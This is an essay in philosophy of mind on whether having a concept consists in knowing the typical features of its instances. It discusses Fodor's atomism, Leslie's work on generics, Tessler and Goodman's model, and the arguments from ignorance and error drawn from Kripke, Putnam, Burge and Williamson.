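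Some psychologists deny that there is any such default. Lawrence Barsalou found that people's typicality ratings change with the context, and concluded that we put concepts together afresh for each task. Machery replies that the changes are moderate. When the same person rates the same items twice, the ratings correlate at 0.8 or more, compared with about 0.5 between different people. He also cites an earlier experiment by Barsalou, in which people took about as long to confirm that skunks stink after reading about a skunk under a willow as after reading about one stinking up the neighbourhood. But they were slower to confirm that one can walk on a roof after reading about the roof's renovation than after reading that it creaked under a repairman. Some information about a thing seems to come to mind in any context, and some only when the context makes it relevant.

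On Machery's account, having a concept requires stored information, which can be false. Someone's concept GRANDMOTHER may include the belief that grandmothers have grey hair, even if she sets that belief aside as soon as she learns that a young-looking woman has grandchildren.

Machery's account doesn't really explain what is wrong with the woman who points to the puddle. It defines a concept of trees as information about trees, so something else must determine that the information is about trees and not puddles. If something did, the information could be entirely false and still be a concept of trees. Machery also doesn't say when two people have the same concept, because he doubts that psychologists need to know. He thinks that philosophers and cognitive scientists who write about concepts have been working on different things. He offers a theory of which information people use when they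 sort things and reason, and that theory has good evidence behind it.

### The statistical view as one of the family

Fodor illustrates what the belief-based views share by varying the song about the old woman who swallowed a fly. If she swallowed a tree, it follows that she swallowed something vegetable, which doesn't follow if she swallowed a fly. On these views, being ready to draw some such inferences is part of having the concept TREE. Fodor allows that the inferences may rest on plain facts, for instance that every adult tree is taller than an inch. If we also allow inferences that are only probable, such as the inference from "it's a bird" to "it flies", we have the statistical view.

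The statistical view is more specific than Davidson's because it identifies which beliefs a person needs, namely those about features that birds reliably have. It is also stricter than Putnam's or Machery's because it requires knowledge, and a person can only know what is true. Someone who has BIRD must therefore be right about birds, not just about what other people expect of birds.

The example of the woman who points to the puddle is weaker evidence for the statistical view than for the family of views as a whole, because she lacks every belief about trees that anyone might think necessary. Davidson can explain why she lacks the concept TREE without supposing that any of the missing beliefs must be about what is typical of trees.

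### "Most birds fly" and "birds fly"

A person who knows that birds fly might believe that most birds fly, which we could check by counting. Or she might believe the generic, "birds fly", without having any proportion in mind. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie gives cases in which only one of these two kinds of claim is true.

We accept that ducks lay eggs but reject that ducks are female, even though there are more female ducks than ducks that lay eggs, since some females are too young or infertile. We also accept that ticks carry Lyme disease, although only about 1% of them do, and that mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus, although very few do. More than 80% of books are paperbacks, but "books are paperbacks" sounds wrong. A generic statement about a kind can therefore be true even if the property is rare among its members, or false even if the property is very common.

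Leslie's explanation is that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which doesn't work by counting. We generalise about dangers from just a few cases. Experiments support this, as people accept unfamiliar generics more readily when the property is dangerous or distinctive. The kind of exception also matters. A duck that lays no eggs lacks a feature, but a duck that isn't female has a different feature in its place, being male.

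Laying eggs, one of the stock features of birds, raises the same problem. Males and chicks lay no eggs, so the probability that a given bird lays them is below one half, even though it is natural to think of this as something all birds do. A defender of the statistical view could replace the feature with having hatched from an egg, which is true of every bird. A substitute is harder to find for ticks, because an uninfected tick has no obvious feature that corresponds to carrying Lyme disease.

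People treat some common properties differently from others. *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2006) reports six experiments on the difference between, for example, dogs having four legs and barns being red. "Dogs have four legs" and "barns are red" are both good generics. But the adults in the experiments also accepted sentences such as one stating that dogs, by virtue of being dogs, should have four legs, or one explaining that an animal has four legs because it is a dog. They did not accept the corresponding sentences saying that barns should be red, or that a building is red because it is a barn. Prasada and Dillingham call the first connection principled and the second merely statistical.

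*Representation of Principled Connections* (Prasada and Dillingham, 2009) also distinguishes principled connections from logical and causal ones. The connection between dogs and four legs isn't logical, because a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. It also differs from a causal connection, because we can explain an animal's four legs by its being a dog without knowing how dogs develop. *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations* (Haward, 2021) further distinguishes features that could support a generic from features that are accidents of one object. A watch may tell the time, be made of steel and be lying on the nightstand. People treat the steel as the sort of thing one could generalise about and the location as an accident, but only telling the time is something a watch does because it is a watch. Children as young as four distinguish principled from statistical connections as much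 as adults do.

This evidence shows that people know more about dogs than a list of percentages, though it doesn't prove that a person must grasp principled connections to have DOG. Even four-year-olds understand that the link between dogs and having four legs differs from the link between barns and being red in more than frequency. Someone who knew only how many dogs have four legs and how many barns are red would miss that difference.

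### Reliable compared with what?

The psychologists Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman think generics are about probability after all. In *The Language of Generalization* (2019), they propose that a speaker uses a generic to tell the hearer that a property is relatively common, and that what counts as relatively common depends on what the hearer already expects.

Let x be the proportion of a kind that has the property. The generic is true if x is above some threshold. The hearer doesn't know the threshold and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so the chance that x is above it is x itself. Before she hears the generic, she has some idea of how common the property is in different kinds, which we can write as a probability distribution P(x) with average E[x]. By Bayes' rule, her new distribution is

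P(x | generic) = x · P(x) / E[x]

A speaker who knows the true value of x can either say the generic or keep quiet. Saying it multiplies the hearer's probability for the true value by x / E[x]. The generic is therefore worth saying if x is greater than E[x], meaning the property is more common in this kind than in the average kind. In the table below, the 1% for ticks is Leslie's figure and the other numbers are invented.

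| Generic | Proportion in the kind | Average across animal kinds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay eggs | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Ducks are female | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ticks carry Lyme disease | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The model's predictions are correct in these cases. About half of almost any kind of animal is female, so a hearer learns nothing new from "ducks are female." Tessler and Goodman also asked people how common various properties are in different kinds, and used the answers to closely predict which generics people would accept.

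Books are a harder case because the model's prediction depends on what we compare them with. Paperbacks are far more common among books than among newspapers and magazines, so on that comparison "books are paperbacks" should sound true. If we compare different kinds of books, such as novels and textbooks, the ratio is near 1 and the model correctly predicts that the sentence doesn't sound true. But we would need some independent reason to choose the second comparison. The model also doesn't separate dogs from barns. Having four legs is more common among dogs than among animals in general, and being red is presumably more common among barns than among other buildings, so both generics come out true. The ratios don't explain why dogs are supposed to have four legs but barns aren't supposed to be red.

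"Reliable" in the statistical thesis therefore can't just mean "frequent". If it did, being a paperback would be part of the concept BOOK and laying eggs would not be part of BIRD. Following Tessler and Goodman's model, one could instead read it as "more common among birds than one would expect", which is still statistical and close to what people need to tell birds from other things. On this reading, however, carrying Lyme disease would be part of TICK, and people had that concept long before doctors identified the disease in the 1970s. One could exclude it by counting only the features a thing has because of the kind of thing it is, since a tick that carries no disease is not defective as a tick. But such features have a principled connection to the kind, and someone could know all the frequencies without knowing which connections are principled.

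## The case for separating concepts from beliefs: being able to think about something

If a defender of the statistical view says that a person can have the concept TICK without knowing about Lyme disease, she needs a reason to require knowledge of any other facts about ticks. Fodor thinks no such knowledge should be required. In *Having Concepts*, he says that to have the concept DOG is to be able to think about dogs as such. On his view, what a person knows about dogs, and how well she can recognise them or reason about them, is not part of having the concept.

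He calls this the "Cartesian" view, after Descartes, and opposes it to the belief-based views, which he groups together as "pragmatist".

### Thinking about dogs as dogs

The words "as such" are there because a person can think about dogs without using the concept DOG. Suppose dogs are Granny's favourite animals. A grandson who has never come across a dog can still wonder how much Granny's favourite animals eat. In a sense he is thinking about dogs, but this doesn't show that he has DOG. He would show that by thinking of them as dogs.

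Davidson likewise held that the dog barking up the oak must think of the oak in some way, but he added that thinking of it as a tree requires many general beliefs about trees. Fodor denies that such beliefs are required.

On most belief-based views, having the concept DOG is a standing condition, like the fragility of a glass. Someone who has it is ready to sort animals or draw inferences in certain ways. Thinking about a dog, by contrast, happens at a particular time. Fodor treats such events as basic and uses them to explain standing conditions. His example is Proust's character Swann, whose obsession with Odette consists largely in being unable to stop thinking about her. The obsession is therefore related to his thoughts as a glass's fragility is related to its breaking.

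Knowing about something also differs from thinking about it in that knowing requires being right. On the statistical view, a person who has the concept BIRD must be right about what birds are usually like. Fodor requires only that she be able to think about birds, whether or not her thoughts are true.

Fodor treats logical concepts in the same way. Peacocke said that a person has the concept of conjunction if she finds three forms of inference compelling. Fodor says she has it if she can think conjunctive thoughts, which are put together in a certain way and are true only if both their parts are true.

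Fodor finds all this plausible on its face but says he hasn't proved it. Most of *Having Concepts* argues against the alternatives, objecting that nobody can say which beliefs count toward having a concept, that knowledge of this kind doesn't combine the way thoughts do, and that a person would need the concept before she could have the knowledge. Even if he is right, he still has to explain what makes a thought be about dogs, if not the thinker's beliefs about them.

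### What makes a symbol mean dogs

Fodor assumes that we think in mental symbols, and that DOG is one of them. His explanation of its meaning starts from a kind of meaning that involves no beliefs. In an example from Margolis (1998), *How to Acquire a Concept*, the number of rings in a trunk depends reliably on the tree's age, so the rings carry information about its age. Another of his examples is the height of the mercury in a thermometer, which carries information about the temperature. In the same way, DOG carries information about dogs if a law connects the presence of dogs with occurrences of the symbol in someone's mind. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, calls the full view informational atomism, which holds that lawful relations of this kind are all there is to a concept's content.

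Like the statistical view, this account depends on a reliable connection. The statistical view requires the thinker to know about the connection between dogs and features such as barking, whereas this account requires a connection between dogs and the symbol DOG, which she needn't know anything about.

Things other than dogs also reliably cause DOG. Suppose a driver glimpses a fox on a dark road and takes it for a dog. She would make the same mistake whenever she saw a fox in such conditions, so foxes in the dark reliably cause DOG too. If a symbol meant whatever reliably caused it, DOG would mean "dog, or fox in the dark", and the driver would have been right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and an account of content must solve it to explain how anyone could mistake one thing for another.

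Problems also arise when no one misidentifies an animal. Thinking about fur may reliably lead someone to think about cats, but CAT doesn't mean fur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs when no dog is around.

One proposal is to count only what causes the symbol in good conditions. In daylight and at close range, the driver wouldn't take a fox for a dog. But Fodor objected that this establishes only what DOG means in daylight. We would still need a reason to think it means the same at night, when she makes her mistake. And the question about Fido causes the symbol even in daylight.

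Fodor's own solution is called asymmetric dependence. DOG means dog if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that dogs cause DOG.
2. Other things that cause DOG do so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause DOG only because those other things do.
3. The dependence in the second condition holds at the present moment, whatever the history of the connections.

We can apply this to the fox by breaking each connection in turn. If dogs no longer caused the driver to think DOG, foxes wouldn't either, because a fox makes her think DOG only when she mistakes it for a dog. If instead new street lamps kept foxes from fooling her, dogs would still make her think DOG. The connection with foxes depends on the connection with dogs, but not the other way round, so DOG means dog and she was wrong about the fox. The same test deals with fur and with the question about Fido.

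The third condition is meant to exclude cases like Pavlov's. Food makes a dog salivate, and after training a bell does too. The bell has this effect only because food had it first, but salivating isn't a thought about food. Fodor therefore requires that breaking the basic connection would break the others at once.

### Trouble with the dependence

Critics have found causes of DOG that don't seem to depend on dogs in the right way. If DOG is a pattern of brain activity, a well-placed electrode could presumably produce it in someone whose DOG had no connection with dogs. The second condition would then fail for almost every concept.

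Another problem is that dogs affect us only through our senses. Suppose every dog produced the same pattern on the retina and this pattern caused DOG. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing DOG, but the pattern would still cause it. The connection with dogs would depend on the connection with the pattern, so DOG would mean the pattern. In fact, many different sights and sounds make us think of dogs. If any one of them stopped doing so, the others still would, so it is hard to find a single connection on which all the others depend.

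It is also hard to explain why foxes should cause a certain brain event only because dogs do. The natural explanation is that the driver takes the fox for a dog and that DOG is her symbol for dogs. But this explanation relies on the meaning of DOG, which the dependence was supposed to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no causal theory is generally agreed to pick out the right causes without already relying on meaning.

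Robert Rupert's later theory doesn't rely on dependence between laws. It applies only to natural kinds, such as animal species. On this theory, a symbol means the kind whose members set it off in the largest share of the person's encounters with them. Suppose a symbol occurred in four of someone's six encounters with foxes, all three of her encounters with dogs and one of her four encounters with wolves. It would mean dog, even though foxes had caused it more times. Electrodes don't matter here, because only a person's actual encounters count and few people have electrodes in their brains. But a city child may think of pigs more reliably when someone asks which animal goes "oink, oink" than when she meets a real pig. If such questions count as a natural kind, her symbol would mean those questions rather than pigs.

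The lack of an agreed theory is a serious gap in Fodor's case, but belief-based theories have the same gap. A belief that birds have feathers can help give the concept BIRD its content only if part of the belief is already about feathers. Margolis points out that prototypes, like definitions, are ultimately built from concepts that can't be analysed further. Those concepts might get their content from connections with the world, in which case belief-based theories would also need something like Fodor's account.

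### A place for prototypes

Margolis compares a concept to a file in a filing cabinet. The label identifies the concept, and the file contains everything the person believes about the things the concept refers to. On belief-based views, a file is labelled "cat" because of its contents, while on Fodor's view it has that label because of its connection with cats.

The contents still matter, because something has to maintain the connection between a concept and the things it is about. Nothing in human biology makes protons cause thoughts of protons. A physicist thinks PROTON at the right moment because she knows what protons do in her apparatus and infers that one is there. Margolis calls whatever maintains such a connection a sustaining mechanism, and distinguishes three kinds for concepts like CAT and PROTON.

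The physicist relies on a scientific theory. Someone else may rely on experts. Putnam said he couldn't tell elms from beeches, but Fodor replies that he could do it by asking a botanist, just as he could use litmus paper to tell acids from bases. A person who relies on experts needs only a little information, such as that English speakers call the trees "elms", and a willingness to consult people who know. The third type of mechanism uses what Margolis calls a syndrome, a set of easily noticed features that reliably indicate the kind. For cats, these might include their shape, the way they walk and the sounds they make.

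A prototype can supply knowledge of the syndrome, but that knowledge isn't quite enough. A skunk made up to look like a cat has the cat syndrome, or nearly so. If a person went by looks alone, her symbol would be connected with everything that looks like a cat. Margolis therefore adds a general belief that some hidden property makes something a cat and causes cats to look and move as they do. Someone who believes this will stop calling the skunk a cat once she learns about its insides, even if she has no idea what the hidden property is.

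Laurence and Margolis say that a concept has the same content whichever set of beliefs sustains its connection to the things it is about. A vet may recognize cats by their anatomy, a child by their shape, and a blind person by their sounds and the feel of their fur. All three have the concept CAT because their beliefs connect them to the same animals, and none of them needs the others' beliefs.

This brings Fodor's view closer to the belief-based ones than his slogans suggest. To have most concepts, a person needs some beliefs about the things in question, though she needn't have any particular belief. The woman who points to a puddle when asked for a tree may have no beliefs that connect her word with trees, in which case she doesn't have TREE. But if she would accept her friend's correction and go on asking people which things are trees, an atomist could say that she already has the concept,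 though Davidson presumably could not.

Many psychologists will find it odd to put prototypes among the contents of the file. If the concept itself has no structure, it seems unable to explain why people recognise robins as birds faster than ostriches. Atomists reply that every theorist explains some behaviour by beliefs that aren't part of the concept. Someone once frightened by a dog may cross the road to avoid dogs because they believe dogs are dangerous, but nobody thinks that being dangerous is part of the definition of a dog. Atomists treat all beliefs about dogs this way. Fodor accepted in 1981 that there was "abundant evidence" that prototypes are psychologically real, and denied only that they are part of what makes a concept the concept it is.

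Margolis and Laurence are uneasy with this answer because it implies that typicality, one of the best-established findings about concepts, concerns only what accompanies them. They suggest a compromise in which a concept has an unstructured core, which refers to things in the way Fodor describes, and a prototype that serves other functions. In *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, Laurence and Margolis (1999) defend counting the prototype as part of the concept because so many psychological generalisations about learning, memory and sorting involve it.

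The compromise makes prototypes part of concepts, but lets people have a concept without knowing the typical features of its instances. Margolis and Laurence say that prototypes partly constitute concepts, and also that having a concept requires no particular inference. These claims are compatible only if someone can have a concept while lacking some of its parts. A psychologist could easily accept this, but it isn't the statistical view as Fodor states it.

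### Two concepts of one thing, and concepts of nothing

If a concept's content is just its connection with a property, two concepts of the same property should be the same concept. But someone can think that there is water in the glass without being able to think that there is H2O in it, although water is H2O. Belief-based theorists can say that the two concepts are associated with different beliefs.

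Fodor replies that H2O is a complex concept with HYDROGEN as one of its parts. A child who has never heard of hydrogen therefore can't have the concept H2O, though she can have WATER. The same answer works for the grandson, whose concept of Granny's favourite animals has GRANNY as a part.

Atomism has trouble distinguishing CHASING from FLEEING if neither concept has parts. When a dog chases a cat that is running from it, the same event involves both chasing and fleeing, so it is hard to see how one symbol could be connected with the chasing and the other with the fleeing. BUYING and SELLING raise the same problem. Margolis and Laurence regard such pairs as the hardest cases for atomism, because the natural way to tell the two concepts apart is by the inferences associated with each.

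An atomist might say that CHASING and FLEEING are different symbols. *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) describes atomists as distinguishing concepts by their reference and their syntax, meaning their form as symbols. That would distinguish CHASING from FLEEING within one person's mind. But it is unclear what would make a symbol in another person's mind CHASING rather than FLEEING, other than how that person uses it in thinking. I think this is the best argument for keeping some inferences in an account of concepts.

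Pigeons raise a related difficulty. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues found that pigeons could learn to sort photographs containing trees from those without, even when the trees were distant or the treeless photographs showed things like celery stalks. If having a concept required only a connection with the things it applies to, the pigeons would seem to have our concept TREE. But Laurence and Margolis think that animals' concepts sometimes differ from ours even when they apply to the same things. An atomist could reply that the pigeons are connected with things that look like trees rather than with trees, since a pigeon presumably wouldn't change its answer on learning that a tree was plastic.

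Concepts of things that don't exist are a problem for the opposite reason. No unicorn or elf has ever caused anyone to think anything, yet UNICORN and ELF are different concepts. Fodor answers that laws connect properties and can hold even if nothing has those properties, so unicorns would cause UNICORN if there were any. This answer doesn't help with Vulcan, a planet astronomers once wrongly believed in, because Vulcan would have been a single object, not a property.

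Another answer is that UNICORN is made up of simpler concepts, such as HORSE and HORN, which are connected with real things. But then nobody could have UNICORN without having HORSE, and at least one concept named by a single word would have something like a definition. Some causal theorists instead avoid the counterexamples by claiming only that the right connection with the world is enough for content. This gives up the claim that content always comes from such connections.

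### Whether thinking is the right ability

Saying that to have the concept DOG is to be able to think about dogs may seem merely to repeat the question. Fodor more or less welcomes this complaint. He says that having the concept of conjunction is being able to think conjunctive thoughts, and asks what else anyone would expect it to be. His claim is informative mainly because it leaves out beliefs and inferences. Davidson and Peacocke would agree that people who have DOG can think about dogs, but would say that this ability consists partly in believing or inferring certain things. Fodor's positive explanation of the ability comes from his account of content, which has its own difficulties.

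The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Fodor on Concept Possession*, argues that the formula is also false. People with legs can usually walk, but having legs isn't the same as being able to walk, because a paralysed person has legs. Likewise, a person may have a concept but be unable to think with it because she has a splitting headache, or because an injury has damaged the part of her brain that does the thinking but not the part that stores concepts.

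McGinn also argues that a person could have the ability to think about something without having the concept of it. Someone might be able to pay to have a concept installed in her head in under a second. She is able to think about the thing, in the sense that she can make herself do so, but she doesn't have the concept yet. Or God might give her the ability directly. If Fodor answered that the ability has to come from having the concept, his definition would be circular. McGinn proposes instead that a concept is a mental representation, which normally gives people the ability to think about something, much as legs normally give them the ability to walk.

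A reader of McGinn's essay suggested that Fodor would dismiss the example of the paralysed legs as the kind of exception psychological laws allow. McGinn replied that Fodor is offering an identity, not a law, and an identity can't have exceptions. A better answer for Fodor is that a person with a headache may well keep the ability to think about dogs while being in no state to use it, just as we say that a sleeping pianist can play the piano. The example of God is also doubtful, because if concepts are parts of thoughts, nobody can think about dogs as such without the concept DOG. The example of the brain injury is harder for Fodor to answer.

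But even if McGinn is right, the belief-based views are no better off, because he says a determined sceptic might form no beliefs at all and still have concepts. Fodor could also adopt McGinn's definition without giving up much. According to *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content*, atomists already hold that having a concept is just having a basic mental symbol with the right form and content.

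In *The Possession of Concepts* (2002), Wayne Davis thinks that theories requiring knowledge, recognition or inference are too demanding, and that informational definitions are "wide of the mark". He defines having a concept as having conceived it at some time and still being able to conceive it. He distinguishes this from understanding or mastering a concept, which require more. He says he has had the concept of neutrons since grade school, though he is seldom conceiving it.

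One could object that Davis's definition only repeats the question, replacing "think" with "conceive". It also rules out innate concepts that a person has never used, which McGinn allows. But someone might learn about neutrons at school, forget everything except the word, and later wonder what neutrons were. For Davis, she still has the concept if she can still conceive it. Fodor could agree if something still connects her symbol with neutrons, such as her willingness to ask a physicist. On the statistical view, she lost the concept when she forgot what neutrons are like, which makes it hard to say what she is wondering about.

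## Can someone have a concept and be wrong about its typical features?

Someone who remembers only the word "neutron" has no beliefs about neutrons to get wrong. More often, people remember a good deal about something, and some of it is false. Hampton notes that many psychology undergraduates appear to believe that spiders are insects. These students seem to be wrong about spiders, and they could hardly be wrong about spiders without thinking about them.

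The statistical view can tolerate a mistake like this, since the students also know that spiders have eight legs and spin webs. But if having the concept SPIDER consists in such knowledge, there must be a limit to how much a person can get wrong or fail to know. Critics of the view think people regularly go past any such limit and keep the concept. Their argument, known as the argument from ignorance and error, has two parts. The first concerns what a person needs in order to have a concept:

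1. If having a concept consists in knowing the features its instances reliably have, then nobody can have the concept without knowing them.
2. Some people can think about a kind of thing without knowing those features, because they have no idea what the features are or because they believe something false instead.
3. Anyone who can think about the kind as such has the concept.
4. So having a concept doesn't consist in knowing the features its instances reliably have.

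The second part concerns what the concept applies to:

1. If the typical features a person knows settle what her concept applies to, then it applies to whatever has enough of them.
2. Some things that lack most of those features fall under the concept, and some things that have them don't.
3. So something else settles what the concept applies to.

In both parts, the second premise needs the most support, and examples provide it. Some examples count against the statistical claim, which is about what makes a concept the one it is. Others count against the belief-based claim, which is about what a person needs to have the concept.

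### Jonah and gold

The best-known examples come from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who was attacking a theory of proper names. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), based on lectures from 1970, he describes the theory as a kind of vote. A speaker believes various things about Jonah, such as that he preached at Nineveh and that a big fish swallowed him. Each property gets a vote, more important properties count for more, and the name refers to whoever gets the most votes. A prototype with weighted features works in much the same way, except that a name has to pick out one individual.

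According to Kripke, biblical scholars generally hold that Jonah was a real prophet but that nearly everything in the book about him is legend. If they are right, nobody has the properties that were supposed to determine whom the name refers to, and the theory implies that there was no Jonah. But the scholars aren't contradicting themselves when they say that people told false stories about a real man.

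On Kripke's alternative, what a name refers to depends on its history. Somebody gives a person a name, other people pick it up, and each new speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. Children who have heard only that Newton was the first to think that a force pulls things to the earth therefore have a false belief about Newton. But a man who gives the name "Napoleon" to his pet aardvark because he likes the sound doesn't have the required intention, so he isn't talking about the emperor. Kripke calls this a better picture rather than a theory and admits that it lacks exact conditions. For example, if a teacher invents a story about a man who squared the circle and happens to use her neighbour's name, it is doubtful that her pupils now have a false belief about the neighbour.

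These examples count against the belief-based claim, since people's beliefs about Jonah or Newton don't determine whom they are thinking about. They don't affect the statistical claim, because Jonah is an individual and has no instances with typical features.

Kripke imagines that gold is really blue and looks yellow only because of an optical illusion caused by the atmosphere where people mine it. On discovering this, people would conclude that gold is blue, not that gold doesn't exist. They would have had the concept GOLD all along, despite being wrong about gold's most noticeable feature. A statistical theorist can accept this, because people would still know that gold is heavy and slow to tarnish. But as Laurence and Margolis point out, we can't tell in advance which of our beliefs about a natural kind will turn out to be wrong, or how many.

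Laurence and Margolis also give an example in which nobody is mistaken. If a new gas spread through the atmosphere and changed the colour of gold, and perhaps some of its other properties, it would still be gold. This counts against the statistical claim, because if gold's usual features made GOLD the concept it is, we could hardly use the concept to think about gold that had lost them.

Ordinary concepts raise the same problem. A typical grandmother has grey hair and bakes cookies, but Tina Turner was a grandmother too. In the invented example with feathers and flight, a plucked penguin would score 0.25, lower than a bat. Laurence and Margolis argue that if being a bird were just a matter of scoring high enough, nobody could misapply a concept, and the driver who took a fox for a dog on a dark road would have been right.

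### Elms, beeches and water

Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He associated "elm" only with the idea of a common deciduous tree, which fits beeches equally well. His word "elm" still applied to elms and not to beeches, as everyone else's does. He knew even less about molybdenum. He could say that it was a metal, but not whether it could be made into a saucepan.

Putnam concluded that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, and that the meaning of a word therefore can't be a concept in this sense. A statistical theorist might agree that he had one concept and two words for it. But Putnam could have wondered whether elms live longer than beeches, and if ELM and BEECH had been a single concept in his mind, that would have been the same as wondering whether elms live longer than elms.

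The example is compatible with the statistical claim. Elms have reliable features that beeches lack, which botanists use to tell them apart, and those features might be what makes ELM the concept it is. But the example counts against the belief-based claim, at least if that claim requires people to know those features, because Putnam had the concept and didn't know them.

In another of Putnam's examples, people know all the usual features of the liquid they call "water". He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, that is like ours except that its lakes and rain consist of a liquid with a different chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750 nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to distinguish the two liquids, so a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth could have had matching beliefs about what each of them called "water". Putnam still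 thinks that the first man's word applied to H2O and the second man's to XYZ.

Putnam denies that the word "water" covered both liquids in 1750. He argues that people who point to a glass and call it water mean the word to apply to whatever is the same liquid as most of what their community calls water. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take a great deal of research. Someone who called XYZ water in 1750 would therefore have made a mistake that nobody could yet detect.

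If Putnam is right, the features people knew can't have distinguished WATER from the concept on the other planet, because those features were the same on both. Someone who equates having a concept with knowing the reliable features of its instances could add chemical composition, since all water is H2O. That would separate the two concepts, but nobody in 1750 knew water's composition, so nobody then would have had WATER.

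Under the statistical thesis, the features that make a concept the one it is must also be the features that everyone who has the concept knows. But Putnam didn't know the features of elms that would distinguish ELM from BEECH, and the features of water that everyone knew in 1750 don't distinguish it from XYZ. I think this mismatch damages the thesis more than any single mistake about what is typical.

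### Arthritis in the thigh

In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) describes a patient who has had arthritis for years. He correctly believes that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that there are several kinds of arthritis. He tells his doctor he is afraid that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

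The patient could have been afraid of having arthritis in his thigh only if he had the concept ARTHRITIS. So he had the concept without knowing something he could have found in any dictionary. This counts against the definition theory and any other belief-based account that requires this particular belief. It counts little against the statistical view, because the patient knew quite well what arthritis is usually like. It also doesn't affect Davidson's view, which requires many true beliefs but no particular ones.

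Burge then imagines the same man in a different community. His body, his experiences and the sounds he hears and utters are the same, but doctors there use "arthritis" for various rheumatic ailments, including some outside the joints, and dictionaries define it that way. So he uses the word correctly when he says he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge argues that in this community the man has no thoughts about arthritis, because he has never come across a word or an idea that applies only to inflamed joints.

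This part of the argument does affect the statistical view. The man is internally the same in both communities, so his stored information about typical features can't by itself make his concept ARTHRITIS. His beliefs do differ between the two cases, since only in the first are they about arthritis. But they differ only because his concepts do, so they can't explain the difference between the concepts.

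### Experts who reject the obvious

Timothy Williamson argues in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) that someone can have the concept VIXEN without believing that every vixen is a vixen. He invents two fluent speakers of English who reject that belief. A defender of the belief-based claim could otherwise have used it as an example, since it seems too trivial for anyone with the concept to lack.

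The first, Peter, thinks that "every vixen is a vixen" can be true only if there is at least one vixen. He also believes a conspiracy theory that foxes have never existed, so he concludes that the sentence is false. The second, Stephen, believes in foxes but has an unusual theory of vagueness. Some female ancestors of modern foxes were borderline cases, and he thinks it is neither true nor false that such an animal was a vixen. On his logic, "if she was a vixen, then she was a vixen" is also neither true nor false when said of one of these animals. "Every vixen is a vixen" is true only if all such conditionals are true, so he doesn't accept it.

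Williamson also cites a real expert, the logician Vann McGee, who in 1985 published apparent counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that allows us to infer q from p and "if p, then q". Shortly before the American election of 1980, the Republican Ronald Reagan was well ahead in the polls, the Democrat Jimmy Carter was second, and another Republican, John Anderson, was a distant third. People had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if it wasn't Reagan it would be Anderson. McGee denied that they had good reason to conclude that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. He may have been wrong, but it would be absurd to say that a leading authority on conditionals lacked the concept IF. This is a problem for accounts like Peacocke's, on which having a logical concept means finding certain inferences compelling.

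Stephen is not a counterexample to the statistical view, since he knows as much as anyone about what vixens are like. Peter is more of a problem, because he doesn't believe there are any vixens, and so doesn't believe that they reliably have any features. At most, he knows what other people say about them.

### Changing the subject

The natural answer is that people who reject such obvious truths mean something else by "every" or "vixen", and so aren't denying what the rest of us believe. This is sometimes right. Laurence and Margolis imagine a man who sincerely reports that he has killed his father but that his father is neither dead nor dying. He is probably not using "kill" or "dead" in the usual sense.

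Peter and Stephen don't seem to be in that position. Their colleagues can follow their reasons and argue with them, and Peter might give up his conspiracy theory if someone showed him a live fox. Williamson thinks a speaker can be unorthodox on one point and still understand a word if she uses it normally elsewhere. One could reply that it still seems to Stephen that every vixen is a vixen, much as two lines in an optical illusion still seem unequal to someone who has measured them. On this reply, having the concept would require the inclination to agree but not the belief. But the inclination could presumably fade after Stephen had worked with his own logic for thirty years, and it is hard to believe that he would lose the concept VIXEN with it.

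The answer also wrongly implies that some people who disagree are talking about different things. Suppose two doctors disagree about the symptoms of measles. Laurence and Margolis argue that if each doctor's concept consisted of the symptoms he associates with the word, the two would be talking about different diseases and would not be contradicting each other. Nor could a doctor ever change her mind about the symptoms of measles, because associating different symptoms with the word would mean she was thinking about a different disease.

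### Relying on other people

A better defence is that other people can supply the knowledge an individual lacks. Putnam calls this the division of linguistic labour. Many people wear gold rings and care whether the gold is real, but only a few need to be able to tell. He compares such words to a steamship, which takes a crew to run, rather than to a hammer.

A statistical theorist could say that the knowledge belongs to the community. English speakers as a group know what elms reliably look like, and Putnam had ELM because he was one of them. This changes the view substantially, since having a concept would no longer consist in what the person herself knows. It also doesn't help with water in 1750, when neither planet had any experts.

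The alternative is to keep the knowledge in the individual by adding a belief about the experts. Putnam knew that elms are the trees botanists call "elms", which is a reliable feature of elms and an excellent sign that something is one. But the botanists' own concept can't depend on a feature like this. If they knew only that elms are what people call "elms", the word would apply to nothing. Kripke makes the same objection to the theory that "Socrates" means the man called "Socrates". Someone who decides to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" hasn't picked anyone out. The feature also can't be part of what everyone with the concept knows, since people in Italy can think about elms without having heard the English word.

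On Kripke's account, a person can rely on others without having any belief about whom to rely on. The person only has to intend to use a word as the previous speaker did, which a child can do without knowing that botanists exist. Burge remarks that his patient could have died just after telling the doctor about his fear. The patient would then never have deferred to anyone, but he would still have been thinking about arthritis. So at most, he needed to be ready to accept correction.

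Belief-based theorists can fairly say that this readiness involves some beliefs, perhaps about words or other speakers. That would be enough to defend a weak form of their claim, but not the statistical view, because these needn't be beliefs about what elms or arthritis are typically like.

### What makes a concept right or wrong

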